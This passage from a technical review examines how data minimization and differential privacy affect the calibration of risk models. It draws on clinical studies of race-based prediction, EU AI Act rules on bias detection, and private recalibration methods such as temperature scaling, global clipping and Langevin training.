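
Collecting less data can also make a model's probabilities unreliable, though in different ways from DP-SGD. If an organisation never records an attribute such as ethnicity, its model may be calibrated for the population as a whole but badly miscalibrated for each group. Fewer records mostly make the predictions more erratic. The effect of deleting records depends on whose they are and how the developer removes their influence from the model.

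### What there is to cut

An organisation can minimize data by dropping whole records, or by leaving out attributes, recording them more coarsely, or adding noise to them. Staab and colleagues consider deleting data after collection a failure of minimization, because the data may already have leaked. Deletion still matters here because the GDPR limits storage as well as collection.

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, turned the legal principle into an optimisation problem. Picture the training data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each attribute. A second table of the same shape, B, has a 1 for every entry that the organisation keeps. The task is to make the number of 1s in B as small as possible, subject to

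loss after training on the kept entries − loss after training on the whole table ≤ α.

Both losses are averages over the whole table, and α is the largest acceptable drop in quality. The entries removed can differ from person to person, so a bank might keep one customer's age and another's income.

The problem cannot be solved exactly in practice, because testing a single choice of B means training a model, and a table of 1,000 people and 10 attributes allows 2^10,000 choices. Ganesh and colleagues therefore fixed the number of entries to keep and used approximate methods to search for a good selection. One of these was an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters its best selections and tests the results.

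They tested this with logistic regression on records of 11,162 customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign. Accuracy fell by 2% when the evolutionary algorithm kept only 18.75% of the training entries, and by 5% when it kept only 6.25%. Five runs that each kept a quarter of the entries had an overlap of at most 25.51%, about what two random selections of that size would share, so hardly any particular entry was "necessary" in the legal sense.

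These reductions are smaller than they look. The researchers filled the gaps in the reduced table using averages and correlations from a separate half of the dataset, which they kept complete. The search for what to discard also requires the full table, so the bank has to collect everything first.

Accuracy can't show whether calibration changed either. In the earlier pneumonia example, clipping raised the ECE without changing the accuracy. The optimisation problem as written would give some protection, because a loss such as log loss rises when probabilities become misleading. But the experiments limited the drop in accuracy instead, and their results don't include calibration.

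### Why less data gave less privacy than expected

Ganesh and colleagues then ran a re-identification attack on the reduced tables. The attacker has stolen a table, already has a person's details from another source, and ranks the rows by how well they match those details. The risk score is the average of 1/rank for the correct row, so it equals 1 if that row always comes first. For a dataset of 1,797 handwritten digits, the score stayed close to 1 for most methods even with only about 20% of the data left. Each image has so many pixels that a fifth of them are still enough to identify it.

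In a reconstruction attack, the thief tries to fill in the missing entries. This risk also remained significant at the highest levels of minimization. When other data make an entry redundant, it is easy to discard but also easy to guess. For example, if a customer's job and age nearly determine their income, the model can do without the income, but the thief can infer it from the job and age.

Removing random rows lowered both risks roughly in proportion to the amount of data removed, because people whose rows are gone can't be found in the table. Removing columns did little to prevent re-identification, because a few distinctive attributes may remain. When the researchers adjusted their method to favour removing those attributes, the re-identification risk for the digits fell by more than half at the same accuracy. Minimization can therefore improve privacy substantially, but only if the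 organisation considers possible attacks when choosing what to discard.

### A missing attribute

Take two groups of equal size, in which 10% and 30% of people have a disease. If the model knows nothing else about them, its best predictions are:

| | Actual risk | Prediction with the group attribute | Prediction without it | Error without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10 points too high |
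| Group B | 30% | 30% | 20% | 10 points too low |
| Everyone | 20% | 20% on average | 20% | None |

Without the attribute, the model gives everyone the same risk score of 20%. This matches the population average, so its ECE is zero, but the score is wrong by ten percentage points for every person, and AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.5. More records would only make the estimate of the average more certain. Recalibrating on the whole population would change nothing, because the model is already calibrated there.

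The error matters when someone acts on the prediction. If a clinic offers a scan to anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%, it would offer one to everyone in group B using the first model and to nobody using the second.

Real models usually have other attributes that partly reveal the group. Suppose each group lives mostly in its own district, and the postcode correctly identifies a person's group 80% of the time. The model can then predict 14% in group A's district and 26% in group B's. Members of group A get an average prediction of 16.4%, and members of group B get 23.6%, so the error shrinks from 10 points to 6.4. If data minimization removes the postcode as well, the error returns to 10 points.

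### Clinical models without race

American medicine provides a large natural test, because many researchers have compared risk models with and without race. The closest match to the two-group example is a model of advanced breast cancer. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model performance*, fitted it with and without race and ethnicity, using 3.3 million screening mammograms from 931,186 women. For women with annual mammograms, the risks in the year after a screening were:

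| Group | Observed risk | Predicted without race | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.083% | 0.051% | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.030% | 0.039% | 1.28 |
| Hispanic | 0.041% | 0.040% | 0.97 |
| White | 0.040% | 0.044% | 1.08 |
| Other or multiple | 0.052% | 0.043% | 0.82 |

With race included, the ratio was 1.00 for every group, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because fitting a logistic regression with a term for each group forces the average prediction to match the observed rate in the data used for fitting. The errors without race are more informative. Leaving race out lowered the share of Black women with advanced breast cancer whom the model placed at intermediate or high risk from 75.3% to 47.5%, and raised the share for Asian women with the disease from 6.1% to 16.7%. Those risk categories guide decisions about more frequent screening and extra imaging.

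The usual summary measures would not have shown this. AUROC fell only from 0.682 to 0.677. The disease is so rare that the average gap between predicted and observed risk across these groups is below 0.0001 on the ECE scale, even though the model underestimates Black women's risk by 39%. For rare outcomes, the ratio of predicted to observed cases is a better check than ECE.

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients after surgery for bowel cancer. Their model without race was almost perfectly calibrated overall, with a slope of 1.00. For Black patients, the slope was 1.51, so the predictions were not extreme enough: too high for patients at low risk and too low for those at high risk. Adding race, with an effect that could vary by cancer stage, brought the slope for Black patients to 1.09.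 (The two confidence intervals overlap, because there were only 554 Black patients.)

Better calibration did not help every group in practice. At a risk threshold of 5%, these are the shares of recurrences that each model missed:

| Model | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| With race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |

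The model that included race missed fewer recurrences in the three minority groups but raised more false alarms in them. It missed more recurrences among white patients. Khor and colleagues combined the two kinds of error in a measure of net benefit. Adding race raised net benefit for Hispanic and Asian patients but lowered it slightly for white and Black patients.

Race can also matter because another attribute can predict an outcome better in one racial group than in another. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, predicted the ten-year risk of bowel cancer for 77,836 people in the southeastern United States. White participants who reported a family history of the disease had 1.74 times the odds of developing it as those who did not. For Black participants, the figure was 0.98, which means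 reported family history had almost no association with the disease.

The probable reason is poor records. Black participants were less likely to report a family history, although they had more bowel cancer, and more likely to say they didn't know. A model without race uses a single weight for everyone (here an odds ratio of 1.26), which is too low for white participants and too high for Black participants. It underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk. Adding race improved calibration for both groups. It also raised the proportion of Black participants in the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk, from 66.1% to 74.4%.

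Similarly, *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer Screening Eligibility* (Landy et al., 2023) found that removing race miscalibrated its models and made far fewer African Americans eligible. By contrast, in *External validation of the international IgA nephropathy prediction tool*, a Thai study of kidney disease, dropping race hardly changed the calibration slope (1.05 with race, 1.01 without). But race probably varies little in a cohort from one country, so it would do little to distinguish between patients.

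### The case against using race

Race is a social category, and critics worry that putting it in a medical formula treats it as a biological cause. Race may stand in for poverty, pollution or poor access to doctors, in which case a model could use those causes directly. Zink and colleagues tested this by adding education, household income and health insurance to their models, and their results held. Landy and colleagues point out that such causes are also hard to measure in a clinic. A hospital that collected all of them instead of race might hold more personal data.

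Some corrections for race have also done harm. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a 2025 review, describes how kidney and obstetric medicine quickly dropped their corrections because the biological justification was weak. In lung medicine, older equations set a separate "normal" for each race, so they could make a damaged lung look healthy. In 2023, the main European and American societies for lung medicine endorsed equations that average lung function across groups. Estimates suggest that this helps doctors recognise lung disease in Black patients earlier. A model that predicts a recorded outcome such as cancer doesn't have the older equations' flaw, and the review also reports warnings that removing race could widen disparities.

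The problem returns when the outcome reflects unequal treatment. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained networks on 376,211 visits to a Boston emergency department to predict whether staff would admit the patient. Staff admitted the patient in 43% of visits by white patients, 29% by Black patients and 25% by Hispanic patients. Adding race as an input lowered the average predicted probability of admission by 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients. The share of admitted patients whom the networks correctly identified fell from 54% to 43% for Black patients and from 49% to 39% for Hispanic patients.

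Both networks were fairly well calibrated in every group, but to past decisions rather than to medical need. For example, if 30% of patients in each of two equal-sized groups need a bed, but the hospital admits 30% of group A and 20% of group B, a model given each patient's group predicts 20% for group B. That prediction is perfectly calibrated to the records but ten percentage points below the need. A model without the attribute predicts 25% for everyone, which is five points too low for group B. Leaving out the attribute therefore reduces the effect of the hospital's bias on group B's predictions, but it also makes the model underestimate group A's need by five points.

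The study can't show whether the lower admission rates were unfair, since patients may have arrived with different illnesses. Licoppe and colleagues suggest that hospitals might use race to audit models rather than to make predictions. That is sensible when the label is a human decision, but it would not fix the errors in the breast cancer model. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that adding race may not help if the label is biased or the model overfits.

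### Fewer records

Random removal of records doesn't push predictions in any one direction, but it leaves more to chance. Say that a model sorts patients into many types and estimates each type's risk as the share of its training records with the disease. The true risk is 20% for every type:

| Records for each type | ECE on new patients |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.097 |

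With ten records for each type, some types will have no sick patients in the training data and others will have four or five. The model then predicts risks of 0%, 40% or 50% for patients whose risk is really 20%. Its predictions are right on average but too spread out.

Collecting fewer records also makes abstention less reliable. With ten records per patient type, the model is at least 90% confident that the patient is healthy for 38% of types, although that answer is right only 80% of the time for every type. If the model abstained whenever its confidence was below 90%, it would still answer for those types, and its answers would be no more accurate than if it never abstained. With 100 records per type, under 1% of types would reach the threshold by chance.

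The bowel cancer study shows the same pattern in real patients. Khor and colleagues also fitted a model in which the effect of every attribute could differ by race, so it had to estimate many effects from one group's patients alone. The overall calibration slope fell to 0.83. For the 490 Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients it was 0.58, meaning their predictions were much too extreme. Fitting a separate model for each group gave similar results. An extra attribute can therefore worsen calibration if there are too few records to estimate its effect.

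Large neural networks don't estimate risks type by type, so we can't predict from these figures how their ECE would change with less data. Measuring the change would require training the same network on random subsets of different sizes.

Removing records selectively can bias the model even if plenty remain. If the organisation keeps a share r₁ of the sick patients and r₀ of the healthy ones, the model learns odds of disease that are r₁/r₀ times the true odds. Keeping every sick patient and a tenth of the healthy ones turns a true risk of 10% into a prediction of 53%. Class weights cause the same distortion, and developers can undo it if they know both shares.

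Ganesh and colleagues warn that methods that select records for usefulness are likely to discard the records of people who resemble the majority, which leaves the minority more exposed to attack. Staab and colleagues point out that methods that anonymise data often suppress rare records instead, which can leave a model with little information about small groups.

Discarding data can also improve a model. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, a group with a true risk of 5% appears to have a risk of 14% (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1). Removing the mislabeled records corrects the prediction, even though the model trains on less data. Removing duplicates can also help, because a patient who appears five times counts five times in training.

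An automatic filter may confuse difficult records with mislabelled ones. If it keeps only clear cases, it will tend to make a model overconfident, as happened when Gollapudi and colleagues removed hard examples along with the mislabelled ones.

### Deleting records later

Deleting the raw data after training does not change the model, but it can make the model's predictions impossible to check. Khor and colleagues followed patients for years after surgery to see whose cancer returned, and Zink and colleagues needed ten years of outcomes. A hospital that deleted its records after two years could not compare such long-term predictions with what happened.

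Short storage periods can also help calibration. If 20% of patients had pneumonia last year and 10% have it this year, a model trained equally on both years predicts 15%, while one trained only on this year's records predicts 10%, which is right for current patients.

Removing people's data at their request is harder once an organisation has trained a model on it. The reliable method is to retrain the model without their records, which gives the same result as never having collected them. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which tries to reach a similar model by adjusting the existing one.

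One simple approach is to reverse the training steps for the deleted records, but this can lower the prediction too far, as the one-parameter pneumonia model shows. The model predicts 0.8 because 80 of 100 similar patients are sick. If ten of the sick patients withdraw, retraining would give 70/90, or 0.78. Reversing the steps for those ten records also lowers the prediction, but nothing stops it at 0.78. Each record's effect on the parameter is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the prediction, so the effect grows as the prediction falls. The prediction therefore keeps falling towards zero unless the developer stops in time or keeps training on the remaining patients.

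Practical methods include safeguards against such runaway changes, and this example doesn't measure how well they work. It does show the need to compare the adjusted model's ECE with a retrained model's, both overall and for patients similar to those who withdrew. Accuracy alone would not reveal a fall from 0.78 to 0.55, because the model would still predict pneumonia for everyone.

DP reduces the need for unlearning, because training without any one person's record would have been almost as likely to produce the same model. The protection weakens as more people withdraw, because ε grows in proportion to their number.

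### Why the two protections pull against each other

DP works best with many records, and minimization takes records away. The simplest case is a hospital that publishes the share of its patients who have pneumonia. Changing one of n records moves this share by at most 1/n, so the hospital can achieve ε-DP by adding Laplace noise of scale

1/(nε).

With a tenth of the records, the noise is ten times larger. Ordinary sampling error also grows, but only by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten). For a true share of 20%, the standard deviations in percentage points are:

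| Records | Sampling error | Privacy noise, ε = 1 | Privacy noise, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 14 |

With 10,000 records, the noise barely changes the share a hospital reports at either setting. With 100 records and ε = 0.1, the noise is nearly as large as the share itself. The hospital could keep the noise constant by raising ε tenfold each time it cut its records to a tenth, but going from ε = 1 to ε = 10 raises the factor in the privacy guarantee from 2.7 to about 22,000.

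DP-SGD follows this rule only roughly, but the abstention experiments of Rabanser and colleagues fit it. In their split ensembles, each of the five models was trained with the full ε but only a fifth of the data. By the formula, this adds 2.2 times as much noise as training each model on all the data with a share of the budget. The split ensembles were worse at abstaining, although having fewer examples would have hurt even without the noise.

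The conflict is smaller if the hospital collects all the records, trains on a random tenth, and keeps secret which ones it used. An attacker then can't be sure that a given patient was in the training data, which strengthens the privacy guarantee. For a total of ε = 1, the hospital can run the private computation on the sample at ε = 2.9, so the noise grows by a factor of 3.4. If the hospital had never collected the other records, the noise would grow by a factor of ten.

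Data minimization mostly complements differential privacy when it limits the number of attributes. A private logistic regression adds noise to one parameter for each column, and the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of columns. Cutting 100 columns to 25 therefore halves it. This is a reason to drop useless columns, but not the one that separates groups with different risks. Adding a group attribute to 100 other columns lengthens the noise by only 0.5%, which is worth accepting to remove a ten-point error.

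### Checking groups without the attribute

Measuring calibration within a group requires knowing who belongs to it. One option is to leave the attribute out of the main dataset and ask a sample of volunteers for it. In the two-group example, 250 people from group B would be enough to detect the model's ten-point error, since their observed disease rate would have a standard error of about three points. The hospital could protect the volunteers with DP. At ε = 1, the noise on the number of sick people would have a standard deviation of 1.4, which adds 0.6 points of uncertainty to the rate.

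Small samples don't work for rare diseases. At the rate that Kerlikowske and colleagues observed, 250 annual screenings of Black women would find an average of 0.2 advanced breast cancers. Their estimate of 0.61 is based on 192 cancers in about 228,000 screenings. Volunteers may also differ from everyone else in health or access to care.

The auditor could also guess each person's group from a surname or address. If the guess is right 80% of the time, the observed risks in the two guessed groups are 14% and 26%, so a prediction of 20% for everyone appears wrong by six points instead of ten. The auditor can correct this by dividing the six points by 0.6, but only if the 80% figure is accurate and wrong guesses are unrelated to the disease. Guessing ethnicity also creates the kind of sensitive information the organisation had avoided collecting.

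European law now permits such checks in some cases. The GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act contained an exception for bias detection, which van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2025) examines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026 and published on 24 July, moved this exception to a new Article 4a of the Act.

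The EU AI Act's *Art. 4a* allows providers of high-risk AI systems to "exceptionally process special categories of personal data" to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must safeguard people's rights and meet a list of conditions, the first of which is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective for this purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two exceptions, one of which is Article 4a.

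The amendment also extended the permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), so a hospital that uses a bought-in model may be able to rely on it. The European Commission had proposed a looser test of simple necessity, but lawmakers restored the strict one. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for the strict test in January.

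There is a good case that calibration checks meet the first condition, because they compare predictions with what happened to real people. The outcomes in synthetic data come from another model, which may have the same errors. The exception is less useful to a developer who wants ethnicity as a routine input, because it covers detecting and correcting bias rather than prediction in general. Age and sex are not special categories under the GDPR, so organisations do not need Article 4a to use those attributes in calibration checks, though data minimization still applies to them.

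## Which repairs restore calibration, and do they hold for large models?

The best-supported repair leaves private training unchanged and recalibrates the model's confidences afterwards, using held-out private records. It cut expected calibration error (ECE) about threefold on average across seven tasks. Repairs that change the training itself have had mixed results. The largest models tested have just over 100 million parameters, and nobody seems to have tried private recalibration on a language model that generates text.

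### Temperature and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by the same positive number T. If T is above 1, the probabilities move closer together and the model becomes less confident. For example, the pneumonia model with clipping at C = 0.1 gave every patient a 0.975 probability of being sick, but only 80% were. A probability of 0.975 corresponds to a logit of 3.66, and 80% corresponds to 1.39, so dividing by T = 2.6 corrects the model's prediction.

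Platt scaling can also shift the scores. With two classes, it replaces the logit z with az + b, and the shift b helps if a model overstates the probability of pneumonia but not of health. With more classes, it replaces the list of logits x with Wx + b, where W is a matrix and b is a list of shifts.

Zhang and colleagues made both methods private as follows:

1. Split the records at random, with 90% for training and 10% for recalibration.
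2. Train the model on the first part with DP-SGD.
3. Keep the model fixed and fit the correction on the second part, again with DP-SGD, by minimising the usual log loss.
4. Release the model and the correction together.

If each step satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, so does the whole procedure, because each record is used in only one step. If a patient's record is in the training part, the guarantee for step 2 limits its effect on the model. The correction depends only on that model and on other people's records, so for this patient it is post-processing. If the record is in the second part, it doesn't affect the model, and the same limit applies to its effect on the correction.

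The split must not depend on what the records contain. If the guarantee is for patients rather than single scans, all of a patient's scans must also go into the same part. Otherwise both steps could use the same patient's data, and the two privacy losses would add up.

The repair can be fitted with DP-SGD, even though clipping causes much of the overconfidence, because a correction with one parameter works with a high clipping threshold. Zhang and colleagues used C = 10 for the temperature, compared with 1 or 0.1 for the models. In the pneumonia example, the largest gradient at T = 1 is about 3.6, so a threshold of 10 clips none of the gradients. With batches of 1,000 and σ = 1, the noise on the average gradient has a standard deviation of 0.01, while the average gradient is about 0.64.

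### How well recalibration works

These are the ECEs at ε = 8:

| Task | Private, uncorrected | Private, temperature | Private, Platt | Ordinary, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.090 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| SUN397 | 0.130 | 0.076 | 0.104 | 0.106 |
| Food101 | 0.154 | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.035 |
| MNLI | 0.166 | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.070 |
| QNLI | 0.149 | 0.092 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| QQP | 0.130 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.089 |
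| SST-2 | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.043 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average 3.1-fold reduction in ECE across the two methods. Their table implies about 3.9-fold for Platt scaling and 2.3-fold for temperature scaling. With Platt scaling, the private model had a lower ECE than the ordinary one on five of the seven tasks. This comparison is slightly unfair because a developer could recalibrate the ordinary model too.

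Giving up a tenth of the training data cost between 0.2 and 1.0 percentage points of accuracy. (The published accuracies are identical for the two methods on every task. Platt scaling can change a model's answers, so these figures may describe the models before the correction.)

The noise added while fitting the temperature did almost no harm. A temperature fitted without privacy gave the same ECE to four decimal places on all four text tasks, and an ECE that differed by 0.0001 on the image tasks. So the noise can't explain why temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.092 on QNLI. The fitting may have stopped too early, since it used a fixed number of passes through the data because tuning that number on private records would have leaked information. Or the model's errors may vary between inputs in a way that no single temperature can correct.

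Platt scaling is less dependable under stricter privacy. At ε = 3, it still worked on CIFAR-10 and Food101. On SUN397, it left ECE almost unchanged (0.281 before, 0.283 after), while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.018. SUN397 has 397 classes, so a full Platt scaling matrix W would have 157,609 entries, each with its own noise. That probably explains the failure, though the study doesn't test it.

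### Changing the clipping

In the first version of their paper, Bu and colleagues proposed a different clipping method called global clipping. It sets a high limit Z, discards any example's gradient that is longer than Z, and multiplies the rest by C/Z. No gradient can then be longer than C, so the privacy guarantee is the same as before. The remaining gradients all shrink by the same factor, which preserves their relative influence.

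In the pneumonia example, Z = 1 keeps every patient's gradient, and training settles at the correct probability of 0.8. But once the predicted probability passes 0.5, Z = 0.5 discards the healthy patients' gradients and keeps only those of the sick. The prediction then climbs towards 1, which is worse than the 0.875 from ordinary clipping at the same threshold. Z therefore has to be high enough to discard almost no gradients.

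If global clipping discards no gradients, it is the same as ordinary clipping with C = Z and a smaller learning rate, so the final version of the paper recommends ordinary clipping with large thresholds. A larger threshold does not increase ε, but it adds more noise relative to the gradients.

The method worked well on small image networks, including the MNIST network described earlier. For the one trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, global clipping reduced the ECE from 20.0% to 3.3%, though accuracy also fell from 47.6% to 43.5%. The pre-trained vision transformer had little to gain, and its ECE rose slightly from 0.9% to 1.1%. However, the largest gap in any confidence bin fell from 58.6 to 27.5 percentage points. (A bin with only a few predictions can determine that figure.)

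When Bu and colleagues trained BERT on the text dataset SNLI with a large threshold throughout, accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 74.1% for a small one. As a compromise, they used the small threshold for the first 95% of training and the large one for the rest, which gave 73.1% accuracy and lowered the ECE from 22.0% to 17.6%, still above the 13.0% of the model without privacy.

Zhang and colleagues tested global clipping on their seven tasks and found smaller gains. ECE fell from 0.154 to 0.102 on Food101 and from 0.130 to 0.113 on SUN397, where accuracy dropped by six points. ECE hardly changed on the text tasks.

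The text result may not be a real test of the method. On QQP and SST-2, accuracy and ECE with global clipping match those of standard DP-SGD to every digit published for both. They also match on MRPC, which is used to test the QQP model on unfamiliar text. Models trained in different ways would be unlikely to agree so closely. The change may have had almost no effect on these runs, or some results may be duplicates.

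### Langevin training

Another approach uses the noise to represent uncertainty. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds noise to every training step in proportion to the square root of the learning rate, so the parameters keep moving among values that fit the data. In theory, they spend more time near the more plausible values, and averaging predictions over this path gives well-calibrated probabilities.

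Because DP-SGD already adds noise, Knolle, Ziller and colleagues (2021) adapted it to Langevin dynamics in *Differentially private training of neural networks with Langevin dynamics*. They tied the noise to the learning rate, so both fall during training and later steps use more of the privacy budget than earlier ones. They also added some noise to each example's gradient before clipping.

| Data | ε | Accuracy, DP-SGD | Accuracy, Langevin | ECE, ordinary | ECE, DP-SGD | ECE, Langevin |
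|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 96.7% | 96.3% | 0.002 | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| Children's chest X-rays | 6 | 78.3% | 78.6% | 0.053 | 0.179 | 0.083 |

Langevin training reduced ECE almost fivefold on MNIST and about twofold on the X-rays, with little change in accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues found that it increased ECE on all seven of their tasks. On MNLI at ε = 8, for example, ECE was 0.263 with Langevin training and 0.166 with standard DP-SGD, while accuracy was 71.9% and 82.8%, respectively.

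The settings may explain much of this. Zhang and colleagues searched over several settings for global clipping, but for the Langevin models they used the values that Knolle and colleagues had suggested for much smaller models. On the text tasks, the Langevin models' ECE was again close to their error rate, so less successful training would also have raised the ECE.

The noise added before clipping is probably a source of trouble, but it can also reduce the bias from clipping, as the pneumonia model shows. With C = 0.1, the model predicted 0.975 when the correct value was 0.8. Suppose each gradient now receives noise with a standard deviation of 1 before it is clipped. The noise will reverse the direction of small gradients more often than large ones, so after clipping the healthy patients' gradients again have a larger effect on average. The prediction then settles at about 0.82.

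The drawback of adding noise before clipping is a weaker signal, since most of what remains is noise. This is worse in large models because the length of the noise vector grows with the number of parameters. The suggested noise has a standard deviation of 0.046 per parameter, which gives a length of 4.6 for 10,000 parameters and about 500 for the 125 million in RoBERTa-base. Clipping the noisy gradient to length 0.1 then leaves very little of the original gradient. The text models still reached accuracies of 72% to 82%, so some signal must have survived.

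Knolle and colleagues don't separate the effects of the two kinds of noise and the falling learning rate. They also acknowledge that their method produces only one set of parameters, so it can't average over many plausible models. Such averaging is the main theoretical reason to expect good calibration. Until someone tunes the method for a larger model, the two studies together show only that it can help small networks and that its settings don't transfer.

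### Why recalibration doesn't improve abstention

As explained earlier, recalibration can't improve abstention if it keeps the answers in the same order. With two classes, temperature scaling always does. If d is the difference between the two logits, the confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−|d|/T)).

This confidence rises with |d| for any T, so changing T doesn't change how the answers rank by certainty. With T = 2.6, an answer with a confidence of 0.99 drops to about 0.85, and a threshold of 0.9 would now withhold it. Without recalibration, a threshold of 0.997 would withhold the same answers.

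With three or more classes, the order can change:

| Probabilities at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40, almost 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.64, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

The second answer is more confident than the first before scaling and less confident after it. Platt scaling can change which answer is more confident even with two classes, because it can raise the confidence of one class while lowering that of the other. Either change could help or harm abstention. Zhang and colleagues fitted their corrections to reduce log loss and measured ECE, so their results don't show whether abstention improved or worsened. Checkpoint disagreement doesn't depend on confidences, so recalibration doesn't affect it.

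### Corrections at a new hospital

A correction fitted on familiar data reflects the model's accuracy on familiar data. If accuracy falls at a new hospital, the corrected confidences will be too high again. Zhang and colleagues applied their corrections to text from other datasets without refitting them:

| Trained on | Tested on | Private, uncorrected | Private, temperature | Private, Platt | Ordinary, uncorrected |
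|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Scitail | 0.217 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.135 |
| MNLI | HANS | 0.479 | 0.354 | 0.348 | 0.269 |
| QNLI | Scitail | 0.267 | 0.135 | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| QNLI | HANS | 0.493 | 0.385 | 0.324 | 0.197 |
| QQP | MRPC | 0.252 | 0.180 | 0.125 | 0.264 |

The corrections helped in every case but left large calibration errors on HANS. The MNLI model was right 52% of the time there, but its average confidence was still about 88% after temperature scaling.

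The obvious solution is to refit the correction on labelled records from the new hospital, but those records are also private. Luo and colleagues (2020), cited by Zhang and colleagues, adapted existing recalibration methods to this situation and proposed a new one, accuracy temperature scaling, which searches for the temperature at which the model's average confidence equals its accuracy.

This is easy to do privately. With n records, changing one of them moves the gap between average confidence and accuracy by at most 2/n, so a hospital can report the gap for one temperature with Laplace noise of scale

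2/(nε).

Trying several temperatures requires several reports, which share the privacy budget. The method's weakness is that equal averages don't guarantee calibration. A model that is overconfident about half its answers and underconfident about the other half could pass without correction.

Labels from the new hospital are often missing. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, finds that existing methods for unlabelled data often fail when the new data differ greatly from the old. Penso instead estimates accuracy on the new data from accuracy on the old data and how much the two datasets differ, then adjusts the model's confidence to match, so a poor estimate would leave the model miscalibrated.

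The thesis also deals with unreliable labels, which matter here because one way to protect people's privacy is to randomise their labels before collecting them. Suppose a two-class model is 90% accurate, and a random fifth of the labels have been replaced by coin flips. The model will appear right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time, and ordinary recalibration would make it underconfident. If the hospital knows the amount of randomness, it can reverse this calculation and recover the 90%. Penso uses a model of the label noise in a similar way.

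### Language models

Temperature scaling is unlikely to fix the false statements of private language models, because no positive temperature changes which word is most probable. If a private model gives 1995 a probability of 0.35 and the correct year, 1994, only 0.30, lowering the temperature makes it choose 1995 more often. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* makes this argument about its fine-tuned models, whose word rankings shifted on new topics but stayed much the same on older ones.

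The usual way of fitting a temperature also minimises the wrong quantity, log loss, which in a language model measures how well the model predicts the next word. On science topics, the study's private model at ε = 16 often predicted the text better than the ordinary model did, but wrote less accurate articles. The researchers also tried an algorithm that allocates the privacy noise adaptively during fine-tuning, but it did not reduce the problem.

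Recalibrating whole answers instead of words would be more promising. A developer could ask the model whether its own answer is true, take the probability it gives to "yes", and fit a private temperature or Platt correction to that score on held-out questions. The problem would then have two classes again and only one or two parameters to fit, so the noise should do little harm even for a very large model. However, the score may not separate true answers from false ones in a privately trained model, and in that case recalibration would not help.

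### Federated models

In federated learning, one correction may not suit every client. *FLAME* (2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning language models across several clients, compares separate and shared temperatures on multiple-choice questions. With standard federated averaging, ECE was 0.098 when each client had its own temperature and 0.116 when all clients shared one. For another baseline, the figures were 0.087 and 0.123.

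FLAME reached 0.064 without a separate calibration set. It uses a Laplace approximation, which estimates the range of plausible parameters from the training data and is unrelated to Laplace noise. These results concern federated learning, which does not by itself provide DP. Under DP, FLAME's second use of the training records would use up more of the privacy budget.

DP would also make it harder to fit a separate correction for each client. By the formula above, a client with 100 records and ε = 1 would add noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points to its reported gap between confidence and accuracy. A trusted server that pooled 10,000 records would need noise of only 0.03 points at the same ε, but a single temperature fitted to the pooled records might suit none of the clients. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025) studies corrections under both federated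 learning and DP, and describes calibration in this setting as mostly unexplored.

### The repairs compared

The strictest privacy budget for each repair usually comes from a smaller model than its largest test:

| Repair | Privacy cost | What it fixes | Largest test | Strictest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private temperature scaling | No extra ε, but a tenth of the training records | Overconfidence that is similar across inputs | RoBERTa-base, 125 million parameters, ε = 8 | 3, on linear image classifiers |
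| Private Platt scaling | The same | Overconfidence, including errors that differ by class | RoBERTa-base, ε = 8 | 3, where it failed on one of three datasets |
| Global clipping or a large threshold | No extra ε, but more noise relative to the gradients | The bias from clipping | RoBERTa-base, ε = 8, with almost no gain | 1.25, on BERT with 7 million trainable parameters |
| Langevin training | No extra ε, if the total privacy loss stays the same | Overconfidence in small networks | RoBERTa-base, ε = 8, where it did worse than DP-SGD | 0.5, on a five-layer digit classifier |

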